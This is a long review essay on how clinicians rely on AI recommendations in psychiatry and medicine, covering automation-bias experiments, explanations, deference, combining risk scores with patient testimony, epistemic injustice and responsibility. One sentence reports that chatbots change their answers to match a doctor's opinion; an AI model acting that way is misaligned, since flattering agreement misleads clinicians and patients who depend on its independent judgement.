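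Although the physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately, they gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. Because they treated fewer patients in the second group, they saw fewer recoveries there, which made the classification look correct. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise this. Psychiatrists get slower and less certain feedback, so they may find it even harder to notice a misleading classification.

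*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians may also defer more when a recommendation is hard to check. That would be a particular problem in psychiatry, where there is seldom a test to consult. But participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study reported less trust in the AI's advice on patients they considered difficult to diagnose.

### Whether explanations help

Clinicians might reject more bad recommendations if they could see the reasons for them. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by varying the explanation that came with each recommendation. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had an empty one, saying only that the recommendation was based on patients' diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The table gives the clinicians'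 average scores. Their average score without a recommendation was 0.36.

| Explanation | With a good recommendation | With a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Empty statement | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Facts from the history | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.39 | 0.33 |

None of the explanations made a significant difference when the recommendation was good. When it was bad, clinicians did worst with the list of facts, the only condition in which they scored significantly below 0.36. The margins of error are too wide to show that the list was worse than giving no explanation.

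The list may have been unhelpful because a clinician could confirm every fact in it without learning whether those facts supported prescribing the drug. A prescribing rule links those facts to the drug, so a clinician who knows the drug can dispute the link.

Ryan and colleagues found that a longer description of the AI tool did not change how physicians responded to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations may still help people use good advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found this benefit among doctors who were not radiologists.

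In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians at a Danish online mental health clinic said explanations helped them trust a screening model. They valued charts of the model's uncertainty and lists of the evidence for and against each prediction. These interviews did not test whether the clinicians could tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones.

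Some newer systems, called agents, search guidelines or use calculators while they work and can show the user each step. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without such tools on 315 medical cases. Three physicians judged the reasoning and ranked the answers of both versions and an older model. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

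The physicians ranked the version with visible tools first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right and in 49 of the 205 (24%) it got wrong. They ranked the version without tools first in 27% of the cases it got wrong, so visible tools seem to have helped them recognise good answers much more than bad ones.

However, these percentages are a weak measure of trust. The physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong. The tools also made the model more accurate, so the physicians may have been responding to better answers as well as to the visible steps.

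### Following advice one distrusts

Clinicians often follow advice they say they distrust. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists rated AI advice lower than a colleague's but relied on it just as much. Choudhury and colleagues' participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

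This is less contradictory than it sounds, because whether people follow advice also depends on how much they trust their own judgement. Suppose a doctor thinks their own diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, the AI's 60% and a radiologist's 75%. The doctor will rate the AI below the radiologist but still follow the AI's advice when no radiologist is available.

Advice can also influence people who do not intend to follow it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors who have seen a diagnosis may then look for findings that fit it. Forming an opinion first does not necessarily prevent this influence, since the physicians in Ryan and colleagues' study were still influenced after recording their own opinions before the AI contradicted them.

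People who distrust AI advice may consider it more carefully but still reach the same conclusion. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to judge advice from AI than advice from a person. They were less likely to agree with the AI only when cases were difficult, and only in one of two experiments. A hospital therefore has little assurance that staff who say they are sceptical of AI will catch its mistakes.

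### What patients trust

Patients' stated trust in medical AI also depends on who or what they think is responsible. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* found that patients trusted an AI service for preparing intravenous drugs less than a human one, perhaps because they felt they understood it less. Outside health care, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a study of 658 people, found that both the quality of a language model's advice and knowing its source affected trust.

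Neither result shows that mental health patients would reject a recommendation because software helped produce it. Patients in the PETRUSHKA and TherapyMatch-D trials seemed to respond well to such recommendations, but a clinician discussed the choice with them, so they may have been trusting the clinician.

### From written cases to the clinic

Most randomised studies of language models as diagnostic aids have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. The participants know that a mistake will not hurt anyone. They might check the model's advice more carefully with a real patient, or less carefully with a full waiting room.

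Experimenters also plant far more errors than a usable tool would make. A third of the recommendations were bad in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, and just over half in Choudhury and colleagues'. If a tool is wrong about five patients in 100 and clinicians accept half of its mistakes, two or three patients are affected. But clinicians could accept a larger share of the mistakes in practice, because people may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

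In practice, clinicians usually see many recommendations from the same tool and can learn some of its strengths. Jacobs and colleagues prevented this by attributing each recommendation to a different model. Their clinicians couldn't judge a model by its track record, which may partly explain why they ignored so much good advice.

A clinician who disagrees with a recommendation about a written case also cannot find out more about the patient. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, health workers who used software to screen for tuberculosis in Manila said that they examined a patient more thoroughly when they disagreed with the software. A psychiatrist who disagrees with a risk score can similarly ask the patient another question or, with permission, phone a relative.

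*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for signs of over-reliance in real consultations with specialists, some of which a chatbot called PreA had helped to prepare. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors used the chatbot well, since they might have written similar notes if they had ignored it.

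The way a service presents a recommendation may influence clinicians as much as their views of AI do. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians decided to assess suicide risk far more often after a pop-up alert than after a less prominent line of text, although the same model produced both. The result does not show which clinicians relied on the model appropriately, because nobody established which flagged patients needed an assessment.

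## When machine, clinician and patient disagree, whose judgement should count?

Researchers who run experiments on reliance can count clinicians' mistakes because they choose the right answers in advance. A clinician with a real patient has to respond to a disagreement before anyone knows who is right. The clinician could defer to the more reliable source and set their own view aside, or treat the software's output as one piece of evidence among others or as a second opinion that calls for further inquiry. The patient may disagree with both, and some disagreements are about what matters to the patient rather than what will happen.

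### Deferring to the more reliable source

A general practitioner who cannot interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist who can. Bjerring and Busch extend this reasoning to software in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that if a system outperforms the specialist in every way that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, practitioners should align their verdicts with the system's. They call this a prima facie obligation, meaning other considerations can override it. These might include practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

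Bjerring and Busch discuss systems they expect in the future, which they assume will have more information than even an expert. That is seldom true in psychiatry, where the clinician has just spoken to the patient. In a study of eye disease that they cite, the software's lead over specialists shrank considerably once the specialists could also see the patients' histories and notes.

Preemptionism, the strictest version of deference, applies Zagzebski's view of authority to software, so that the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* sets out the argument for this view before rejecting it. The argument is that if a model is right more often than a clinician, any compromise between the two pulls the final judgement towards the less accurate source. Grove and Meehl made a similar argument against overriding a formula, except in cases like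 the broken leg, where the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered a harder case, in which neither side is clearly better. A dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence, and the dermatologist cannot see how the algorithm reached its answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reports that Grote and Berens thought deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, because it had probably learned from several experts' opinions. But it would also have learned any mistake the experts shared, and equal confidence is a poor guide to which is right unless both are well calibrated.

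Lange's main objection to preemptionism is that even a very reliable system may not have considered everything the user knows, though its success can lead people to assume it has. A colleague's hesitation gives some warning that their opinion is doubtful, but software may present a poor answer in the same way as a good one. A doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained output is also left without any reasons.

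*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, and that people are not obliged to rely on a system just because it predicts accurately. But clinicians can rely on a blood test without regarding it as an expert, so denying that software is an expert does not settle how much weight its output deserves. Seeing software as an expert may still affect how clinicians behave. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma software, warns that once clinicians think of AI as an "expert guide", they will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice.

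Lange proposes deferring to a proven system by default, with four exceptions. A clinician should hold back if:

- the question is outside the area in which the system was validated;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the clinician has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

These exceptions would come up constantly in psychiatry. A service may use a model validated on adults to assess a 15-year-old, and patients often say things in an interview that are not in their records.

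Lange calls this a "total evidence" view because the system's output is meant to add to the clinician's reasons, not replace them. In practice, the clinician still defers to the system unless an exception applies. When one does, the clinician should reconsider, but the rule doesn't specify how far to move from the system's estimate.

### Combining a score with what the patient says

Probability theory can answer that question if the clinician can put rough numbers on the evidence. Suppose a patient belongs to a group in which 2% of people attempt suicide over the period that matters. A model gives the patient a low score. People who will make an attempt are half as likely to receive such a score as people who will not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. The patient then tells the clinician about a suicide plan, which the model had no information about. Such disclosures are ten times as common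 among people who will make an attempt, so the likelihood ratio is 10. (These numbers are invented.) The clinician multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

1/49 × 0.5 × 10 = 10/98

| Evidence the clinician counts | Odds of an attempt | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Low score only | 1 to 98 | 1% |
| Disclosed plan only | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Both | 10 to 98 | 9% |

A clinician who deferred to the model would put the risk at 1%, while one who ignored the model would put it at 17%. If the service offers intensive follow-up to anyone whose risk is at least 5%, this patient would not get it if the clinician deferred to the model.

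The calculation is valid only if the model's score and the patient's disclosure are independent given the outcome. Imagine 10,000 such patients, of whom 200 will attempt suicide. The model gives low scores to 80 of those 200 (40%) and to 7,840 of the other 9,800 (80%). Half of those who will attempt suicide disclose a plan, compared with 5% of the rest. If the score and disclosure are independent in this way, these disclosure rates also hold among patients with low scores, so 40 of the 80 disclose a plan, as do 392 of the 7,840. Of these 432 patients, 40 (9%) will attempt suicide.

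If a nurse recorded the plan last week and the model used that note, multiplying by 10 would count the plan twice. The clinician might still suspect the model gives plans too little weight. To find out, the service would have to check how often low-scoring patients with recorded plans go on to attempt suicide.

Partial overlap is probably more common. If a patient has a high score (likelihood ratio 6) and discloses a plan (likelihood ratio 10), multiplying the odds by both ratios would raise the estimated risk from 2% to 55%. But the score may be high because of severe depression and recent attempts, and many patients with that history have plans. If the plan multiplies the odds by only 3 once the score is known, the estimated risk is 27%.

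A low score is also less informative for some patients. A person who has just moved to the area may score low only because their record is nearly empty. For such patients the score's likelihood ratio may be close to 1, in which case their risk if they disclose a plan would be nearer to 17% than to 9%.

The clinician will rarely have a measured likelihood ratio for what a patient says, and the final risk depends heavily on that ratio. A ratio of 3 for the plan would give a final risk of 3%, while a ratio of 30 would give 23%. The calculation shows the clinician which assumption matters most, though it cannot remove the uncertainty.

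Intuition is even harder to quantify. Pierotti and Cremaschi argue that a clinician's emotional response to a patient can be a source of information, much of it difficult to put into words. They acknowledge that supervisors often help to explain a patient's problems without having met the patient, which is a difficulty for this view. They also accept that their view would be weaker if AI systems could produce equally good explanations from the conversation alone. A clinician who feels uneasy about a patient has good reason to ask another question, but cannot say how much that feeling should change the estimate without a record of how often such feelings prove right.

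*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a simpler way to combine opinions, which is to average the probabilities that the clinician and the algorithm assign to each possible diagnosis. Averaging works well when both have judged the same facts, because some of their errors cancel out, but it works badly when they have different facts. For example, if the model's evidence alone would raise a patient's risk from 2% to 10%, and independent evidence from the interview would do the same, the average is 10%, but multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 38%.

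### Asking another clinician

When two doctors disagree, each can ask for the other's reasons, and either may change their mind. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a doctor cannot settle a disagreement with diagnostic software this way, because the software responds to data, not arguments. The doctor must then either accept a diagnosis they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain where it went wrong.

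Chatbots respond to arguments, but a doctor's opinion can also sway them, so a chatbot changing its answer to match the doctor's is weak evidence that the doctor was right.

Under Kempt and Nagel's proposed "rule of disagreement", the physician makes a diagnosis before consulting the software. If the software's result matches the diagnosis, no further step is needed, but if it contradicts the diagnosis, the physician must get a second opinion from another physician. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary of their paper, they acknowledge that some physicians might run the software first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest that professional ethics, or software that only reacts to a physician's diagnosis, could prevent this.

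Having a second physician settle disagreements between the first physician and the software may add little accuracy. Suppose the first physician is right about 70 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, the software is right about 80, and both are wrong about the same ten. They disagree about 30 patients, and the software is right about 20 of them. If the second physician is right about 70% of those 30, 81 of the 100 final diagnoses will be correct, compared with 80 if the first physician had always followed the software. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so the second physician could well be right less than 70% of the time.

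The rule also does nothing about the ten patients whom both the physician and the software get wrong, because agreement does not trigger a review. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand argue for a symmetrical burden of proof, which would apply to agreement as well as disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues also object to treating agreement as unproblematic, and cite other researchers' term for a shared mistake, "false confirmation". A service could catch some of these mistakes by having a second clinician review a random sample of cases in which the first clinician and the software agree.

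Accuracy is only part of Kempt and Nagel's case for their rule. They argue that a physician who follows the software because of its track record has chosen one opinion over the other without resolving the disagreement, and that somebody must still be able to justify the diagnosis. They would relax the rule where no doctor is available, because getting some diagnosis then matters more.

Their rule has another advantage in psychiatry. A second radiologist usually looks at the same image as the first, but a second psychiatrist can interview the patient again and may hear something new. This could be more useful than the second psychiatrist's opinion of the first one's notes.

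A second opinion also takes time and may not settle the disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would prefer to monitor the patient without medication. Treatment cannot wait long, and a second doctor might suggest a third option. The first doctor could instead choose a short course of blood thinners, which would partly follow the system's advice.

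Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure suits every disagreement. They would first ask what the disagreement is about. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, such as how unwell the patient looks. The two may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, or their recommendations may reflect different values.

Different sources of disagreement call for different responses. If evidence is missing, a clinician can supply it or look for more. A disagreement over how much weight to give the evidence calls for data on how similar patients fared, and a disagreement over values calls for a conversation with the patient. Compromise is sometimes possible, such as daily home visits instead of admission, but a service must either detain someone or not.

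### When the patient's account loses to the score

A patient's account is evidence too, and a clinician can wrong the patient by giving it too little weight. McCradden and colleagues use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. It takes two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when people believe a speaker less than they should, for example because they think people with mental illness are confused or unstable. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts to understand or explain their own experience. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when it had no name and a victim might have mistaken it for flirting.

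McCradden and colleagues argue that ranking AI above a patient's testimony can lead clinicians to treat the output as objective and the patient's report as inferior evidence. If earlier clinicians described the patient in stigmatising terms, a model that uses those records may also perpetuate their distrust. Patients whose experiences do not fit the model's categories may struggle to make themselves understood, and few people yet have the language to explain how an algorithm has harmed them.

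McCradden and colleagues present three cases, one of which is a hypothetical emergency patient whom a model scored as low risk because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. They accept that an emergency department is not always the right place for such a patient, but they argue that a clinician should decide this by evaluating the patient, not from the model's output alone.

The staff trusted the wrong source, and they also overlooked the patient's request for relief from severe distress. The model estimated acute risk, but someone who is unlikely to attempt suicide this week may still need urgent care. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have answered the patient's request.

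In the second case, a woman is having an operation after which patients normally receive opioids. Software built into the local prescription monitoring programme rates her at high risk of opioid use disorder, and the physician refuses to prescribe opioids. She explains that she has chronic pain from endometriosis, that only opioids relieve it, and that she has taken them when needed for more than a decade without problems. The physician knows that the software is widely used, so assumes that she is unreliable. McCradden and colleagues add that some American physicians may be legally required to consult such programmes, which puts more pressure on them to believe the score.

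The software's wide use does not show that it is accurate or that this patient is lying. Her years of prescriptions may have raised her score, in which case the same history supports two opposite conclusions. Her statement is not decisive either, because someone with an opioid problem might say the same thing, but the physician can check much of it against her pharmacy records and with her regular doctor. Even if the risk is real, she will be in pain after the operation, so the physician could prescribe a small supply and arrange an early follow-up.

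In the third case, a patient's online joke about a balcony set off an app's alert, and the psychiatrist applied for a compulsory evaluation despite the patient's denial. The psychiatrist can read the post, so treating the alert as separate evidence would count the same joke twice. The patient's denial is only somewhat reassuring, because people who intend to kill themselves may also deny it, especially if they fear being detained. Suppose the post implies a 5% risk, and that 95% of people who are not suicidal would deny being suicidal, compared with 50% of those who are. The denial then lowers the risk to just under 3%. On these invented figures, a voluntary follow-up call might be reasonable, but the risk is far too low to justify compulsion.

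Always believing the patient would lead to good decisions in all three cases, but it would fail patients who hide their intentions. The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a clinician wrongly believes a request for help, the service loses some time or a bed for the night. If the clinician wrongly believes a denial, the patient may die, and if they wrongly disbelieve one, the patient may lose their freedom.

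Giving more weight to a score than to a patient's account is not always an injustice. Testimonial injustice means giving a person less credibility than they deserve, and how much they deserve depends partly on the other evidence. A psychiatrist who doubts a patient's denial because a relative has found a farewell letter does not commit this injustice. In the hypothetical cases, the clinicians discounted what the patient said because of a prediction, without checking whether the prediction was already based partly on that information or could be wrong.

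### Whether humility is enough

McCradden and colleagues propose epistemic humility as the remedy, which means acknowledging the limits of both the clinician's and the system's knowledge and treating decisions as open to revision. A humble clinician balances scientific evidence, professional judgement and the patient's own experience, and asks for the patient's account because many patients do not feel able to volunteer it.

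In the emergency case, the clinician would accept that the patient is in distress. They would either admit the patient despite the prediction, if the hospital had room, or refer them to outpatient care with more support, such as check-in calls, a change of medication and a faster appointment. When a prediction influences a recommendation, the clinician would tell the patient how researchers evaluated the system and how the prediction was used.

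One reply is that clinicians disbelieved patients long before they had software. Staff who distrust people with borderline personality disorder might have turned the emergency patient away even without a score. McCradden and colleagues acknowledge that many patients already say they are not told the reasons for their treatment or feel unable to challenge it. We should therefore compare care that uses the model with how the same staff would have treated the patient without it, not with an ideal listener, and we can't do that from hypothetical cases.

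Software could also reduce some kinds of unfairness. McCradden and colleagues accept that race and ethnicity can bias psychiatric diagnoses, and that AI may help to remove inconsistencies between clinicians. But consistency only helps if the rule is a good one. A model could consistently give low priority to everyone with a certain diagnosis, which would be unfair to all of them. This kind of bias is easier to find in a model than in a clinician, though, because a hospital can rerun the model without the diagnosis.

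The biggest problem with humility is that it does not tell a clinician which source to follow. A humble clinician has reason to doubt the score, the patient's account and their own impression. Pierotti and Cremaschi, who also recommend humility, point out that patients may not fully understand the causes of their distress, or may hold things back out of shame. In the case of the joke, humility could even lead to the wrong decision, because a psychiatrist who doubts their ability to recognise suicidal intent may insist on a compulsory evaluation to be safe.

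McCradden and colleagues' advice for the emergency patient is sensible, but it depends on both humility and the judgement that turning away someone in danger is worse than giving extra support to someone who would have been safe. To decide, a clinician needs some idea of how strong each piece of evidence is and how much harm each mistake would do. Humility helps by encouraging the clinician to hear the patient before settling on an estimate, and to arrange a follow-up in case the decision was wrong.

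### Disagreements about what matters

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same predictions. Consider a patient with schizophrenia who wants to stop taking an antipsychotic. Suppose an accurate model predicts that staying on the drug will lower the chance of relapse over the next year from 40% to 20%, but carries a 50% chance of severe drowsiness that the patient would otherwise avoid. If these are the only considerations, the drug is worth taking when

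20% × harm of a relapse > 50% × harm of the drowsiness

or, in other words, when a relapse would be more than two and a half times as bad as the drowsiness. A patient who lost a home and a marriage during the last relapse may think it far worse than that. Another patient, whose relapses have been short and mild, may care more about staying awake at work. A better model could correct the 20% and the 50%, but it could not tell either patient how bad a relapse would be for them.

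Being accurate doesn't give the clinician any special claim to answer that question either. They can describe what a relapse is usually like, ask what happened last time and correct misunderstandings. If the patient refuses the drug because they believe it is addictive, the dispute is about a fact, and the clinician should explain the evidence. If the patient still refuses because of the drowsiness, the disagreement is about values.

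Ranking treatments by their chance of preventing relapse assumes that relapse matters most. Even when designers want a tool to be cautious, they have to choose which harm it should prioritise avoiding. Pozzi and colleagues observe that, for the patient with the clot, the system's and the doctor's recommendations were both meant to avoid risk, but the system prioritised the clot and the doctor prioritised the bleeding. The patient was worried about bleeding because of a bad experience with blood thinners. Similarly, a psychiatrist may consider admission the safe choice because it could prevent a suicide, while the patient thinks it safer to stay at home and keep a job.

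Bjerring and Busch agree that a patient's values can override the obligation to follow a superior system. If the recommended treatment conflicts with what the patient wants, the doctor and patient can look for another. But they think opaque software still damages shared decision-making. In their hypothetical example, a highly accurate system recommends removing both of Mary's breasts to treat an aggressive cancer. She would prefer hormone treatment, but the system gives it a low chance of success. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why the chances differ, so they conclude that Mary cannot make a fully informed choice.

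Mary would want to know why, especially if the answer might show that the low figure did not apply to her. But she could still learn how much worse patients like her had done on hormone treatment and how certain that was. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can help meet the need for explanation. Bjerring and Busch reply to a similar point about drugs that work in unknown ways. They argue that a doctor can at least tell the patient how the drug was tested and on whom, while an opaque system may combine hundreds of facts in ways that make no sense to anyone. That is true of how the system calculates, but its developers can still report who took part in its validation and how accurate it was for them. If they have not, the doctor has a good reason not to rely on it for a decision like Mary's.

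Some patients seem to want this division of labour. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, people at high risk of cardiac arrest told interviewers that they considered AI predictions more objective than a doctor's. But they still wanted a doctor to check that the software was reliable, and to talk through with them whether a treatment such as an implanted defibrillator would fit into their lives. Patients with mental illness might answer differently, particularly if they have experienced compulsory treatment.

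A patient's values do not settle every question. A patient who prefers 20 sessions of therapy to six may be right that more sessions would suit them, but the service also has to consider everyone else on the waiting list. An accurate model can predict how much each person would gain from the extra sessions, but the service must still decide whether to give them to those who would gain most, are most ill or have waited longest.

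## Can a clinician be responsible for a decision that a machine has shaped?

Patients tend to want a person to answer for decisions about their care, even when software helped to make them. "There has to be a physician behind it," one patient said in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians in the study agreed that they remained responsible, but pointed out that they had no control over how the software was built.

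The case for keeping responsibility with a professional is that a responsible person must be able to explain a decision and face the consequences. If a psychiatrist sends a patient home and the patient dies, the psychiatrist has to face the family, explain the decision and show that it took account of the patient's circumstances. A regulator can then order retraining or end the psychiatrist's career. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, describe this responsibility as looking both forward and back. A code of conduct sets out what clinicians must do for their patients, and fitness-to-practise hearings hold them to it afterwards.

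A chatbot can imitate responsibility by writing an explanation or an apology, but the explanation may leave out what determined its answer, and the chatbot has no licence or income to lose. A hospital that switches off a faulty model protects later patients without punishing anyone. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, go further and argue that AI cannot be responsible because it lacks consciousness and cannot respond to another person's suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be conscious, but whatever the answer, current software cannot be responsible, because it has no professional duties and nobody could enforce them if it did.

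Some person or organisation must therefore answer for the decision, but that does not mean the clinician must do so alone. A hospital or a company can also explain itself, pay compensation and lose its right to operate.

### Answering for harm and deserving blame

People can owe an explanation for harm that was not their fault. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child. The driver has done nothing wrong but still owes the family an explanation. According to another philosopher, Maximilian Kiener, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be there owes no explanation. Unlike the driver, who has a duty to avoid hitting people, this person had no duty to guard against the harm.

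Clinicians have a duty to protect patients from harm. On this view, a psychiatrist must answer for a missed suicide risk even if the software was misleading and the psychiatrist acted reasonably. But the psychiatrist is to blame only if they were in a position to know that something was wrong and had enough control to prevent the harm.

Opaque software can deprive a clinician of both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine changes its own rules as it learns, neither its users nor its makers can predict its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. On this view, society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

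Many clinical models do not change in this way. REACH VET's equation stays the same until somebody retrains it, so its makers can test it before anyone relies on it. Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap even when software is opaque. Giubilini describes Daniel Tigard's view that people who choose to use an opaque tool are responsible for that choice, just as they are responsible for decisions shaped by biases they do not notice. A doctor who followed a tool's wrong diagnosis could reply that the tool was, on average, better than their own judgement.

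Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini also discusses, think this defence assumes what it needs to prove. A tool can be more accurate than a doctor and still not be good enough. Patients may be entitled to a longer assessment, for example, and not just to the better of a hurried clinician's judgement and a tool's score. Giubilini notes that the duty to provide this would fall more on the health system than on the individual doctor.

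### The moral crumple zone

After an accident involving an automated system, people often blame the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the operator protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because a misleading reading made them think there was too much water. Early news reports blamed human error. But the designers had decided what the control room would display, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with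 a pipe, which workers were trying to unclog when the accident began.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, think clinicians are heading for the same position. A typical tool gives a recommendation that the clinician can only accept or replace, so the clinician checks the machine's output and carries the legal risk. Lawton and colleagues compare this with driver-assistance systems. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over safely.

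Psychiatrists expect to be blamed for bad decisions that a machine has shaped. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one imagined a case in which a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient then dies by suicide, and said, "It’s still the psychiatrist’s fault." A clinician interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* worried about being liable for a warning that arrived during a few days of sick leave. Another thought clinicians would be less liable if a whole care team saw the warnings and shared the follow-up.

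An employer usually pays any compensation, but Smith and colleagues point out that a lawsuit can still harm the clinician professionally and personally. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians can develop depression or post-traumatic stress after a serious incident. Learning from the mistake helps some of them cope, but they cannot learn from it if nobody can explain why the software was wrong.

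A defender of the present arrangement could say that the clinician in charge is there to catch bad advice, whether from a colleague or a computer. Smith and colleagues reply that services use these systems because they are supposed to find things clinicians cannot. A surprising recommendation may therefore be a mistake or a discovery, and the clinician may be unable to tell which.

This reply is right about some errors but not all. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a discharge-planning algorithm that might send home a patient who cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs and no lift. A clinician who asks about the patient's home will spot the problem. But no clinician could discover, by seeing patients one at a time, that a model underestimates the risk for people who have recently moved to the area. It is fair to hold clinicians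 responsible for overlooking facts that an ordinary assessment would reveal, but not for overlooking flaws that appear only across thousands of records.

### What a clinician needs in order to oversee software

To oversee a system properly, a person needs time, information, skill and the freedom to depart from its output. Janhonen and colleagues argue that many products sold as decision support amount to "decision substitution", meaning that the software is too complex for anyone to assess the factors behind its recommendation in the time available. Their test is too strict, because it would count against even a well-tested tool like PETRUSHKA, whose calculations no family doctor could check during an appointment. A clinician has to find out whether the calculation suits the patient, but does not have to repeat it.

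Checking alerts takes time. If a clinician receives 30 alerts a week and needs ten minutes to compare each with the record and the patient's own account (these numbers are invented), the checks take five hours. A clinician without those hours will approve some alerts unread or ignore them. Janhonen and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages people to save effort, and that constant alerts and checks that feel like rubber-stamping add to fatigue. AI could also relieve some of the pressure. Fink-Samnick (2026), in *Mental Health and AI in Case Management*, cites a study of AI transcription in which burnout among behavioural health clinicians fell from 51% to 38%. Whether such tools improve oversight depends partly on whether managers use any time saved for checking alerts or for extra appointments.

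The clinician also needs to know what the score predicts, what information went into it and who the developer tested it on. Much of this is outside the clinician's control. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a doctor who does not know that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

Clinicians find it difficult to judge their own skill. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but its misleading advice contributed to nearly half of the errors they made while using it. Every clinician the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. Janhonen and colleagues conclude that experts are no better protected than beginners, because complacency is partly a learned habit. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists resisted wrong advice better than other doctors, but the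 experiment was short, and complacency may take months to develop.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues warn that clinicians who come to rely on software can lose the skills they need to notice its errors, and that early-career clinicians may never acquire them, a problem known as "never-skilling". Clinicians can also absorb a system's biases and repeat them when working without it.

If clinicians lose skill, a system could become more dangerous even if the software stays the same. Suppose a tool is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 patients, and clinicians at first catch 30 of these mistakes. If they catch only ten after two years of using the tool, the mistakes that get through double from 20 to 40. A psychiatric service might not notice, because its clinicians seldom learn whether a judgement was right. To find out, it could have clinicians assess some patients before seeing the tool's score and track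 the accuracy of those assessments from year to year. It would also need to track clinicians who did not use the tool, in case accuracy was changing for some other reason.

Some psychologists already worry about losing their skills. For *Algorithmic reconfiguration of mental health care*, Banfi and Crescentini (2026) interviewed 14 Italian psychologists between May and July 2025. They broadly accepted software that scored tests, summarised notes or arranged appointments, but were reluctant to let it diagnose patients or interpret their problems. They feared that algorithms would gradually displace their judgement. One thought that people with traditional training could use AI as a support, while those who relied on it directly might skip crucial steps. These are fears reported by a small sample, and nobody tested the psychologists' skills.

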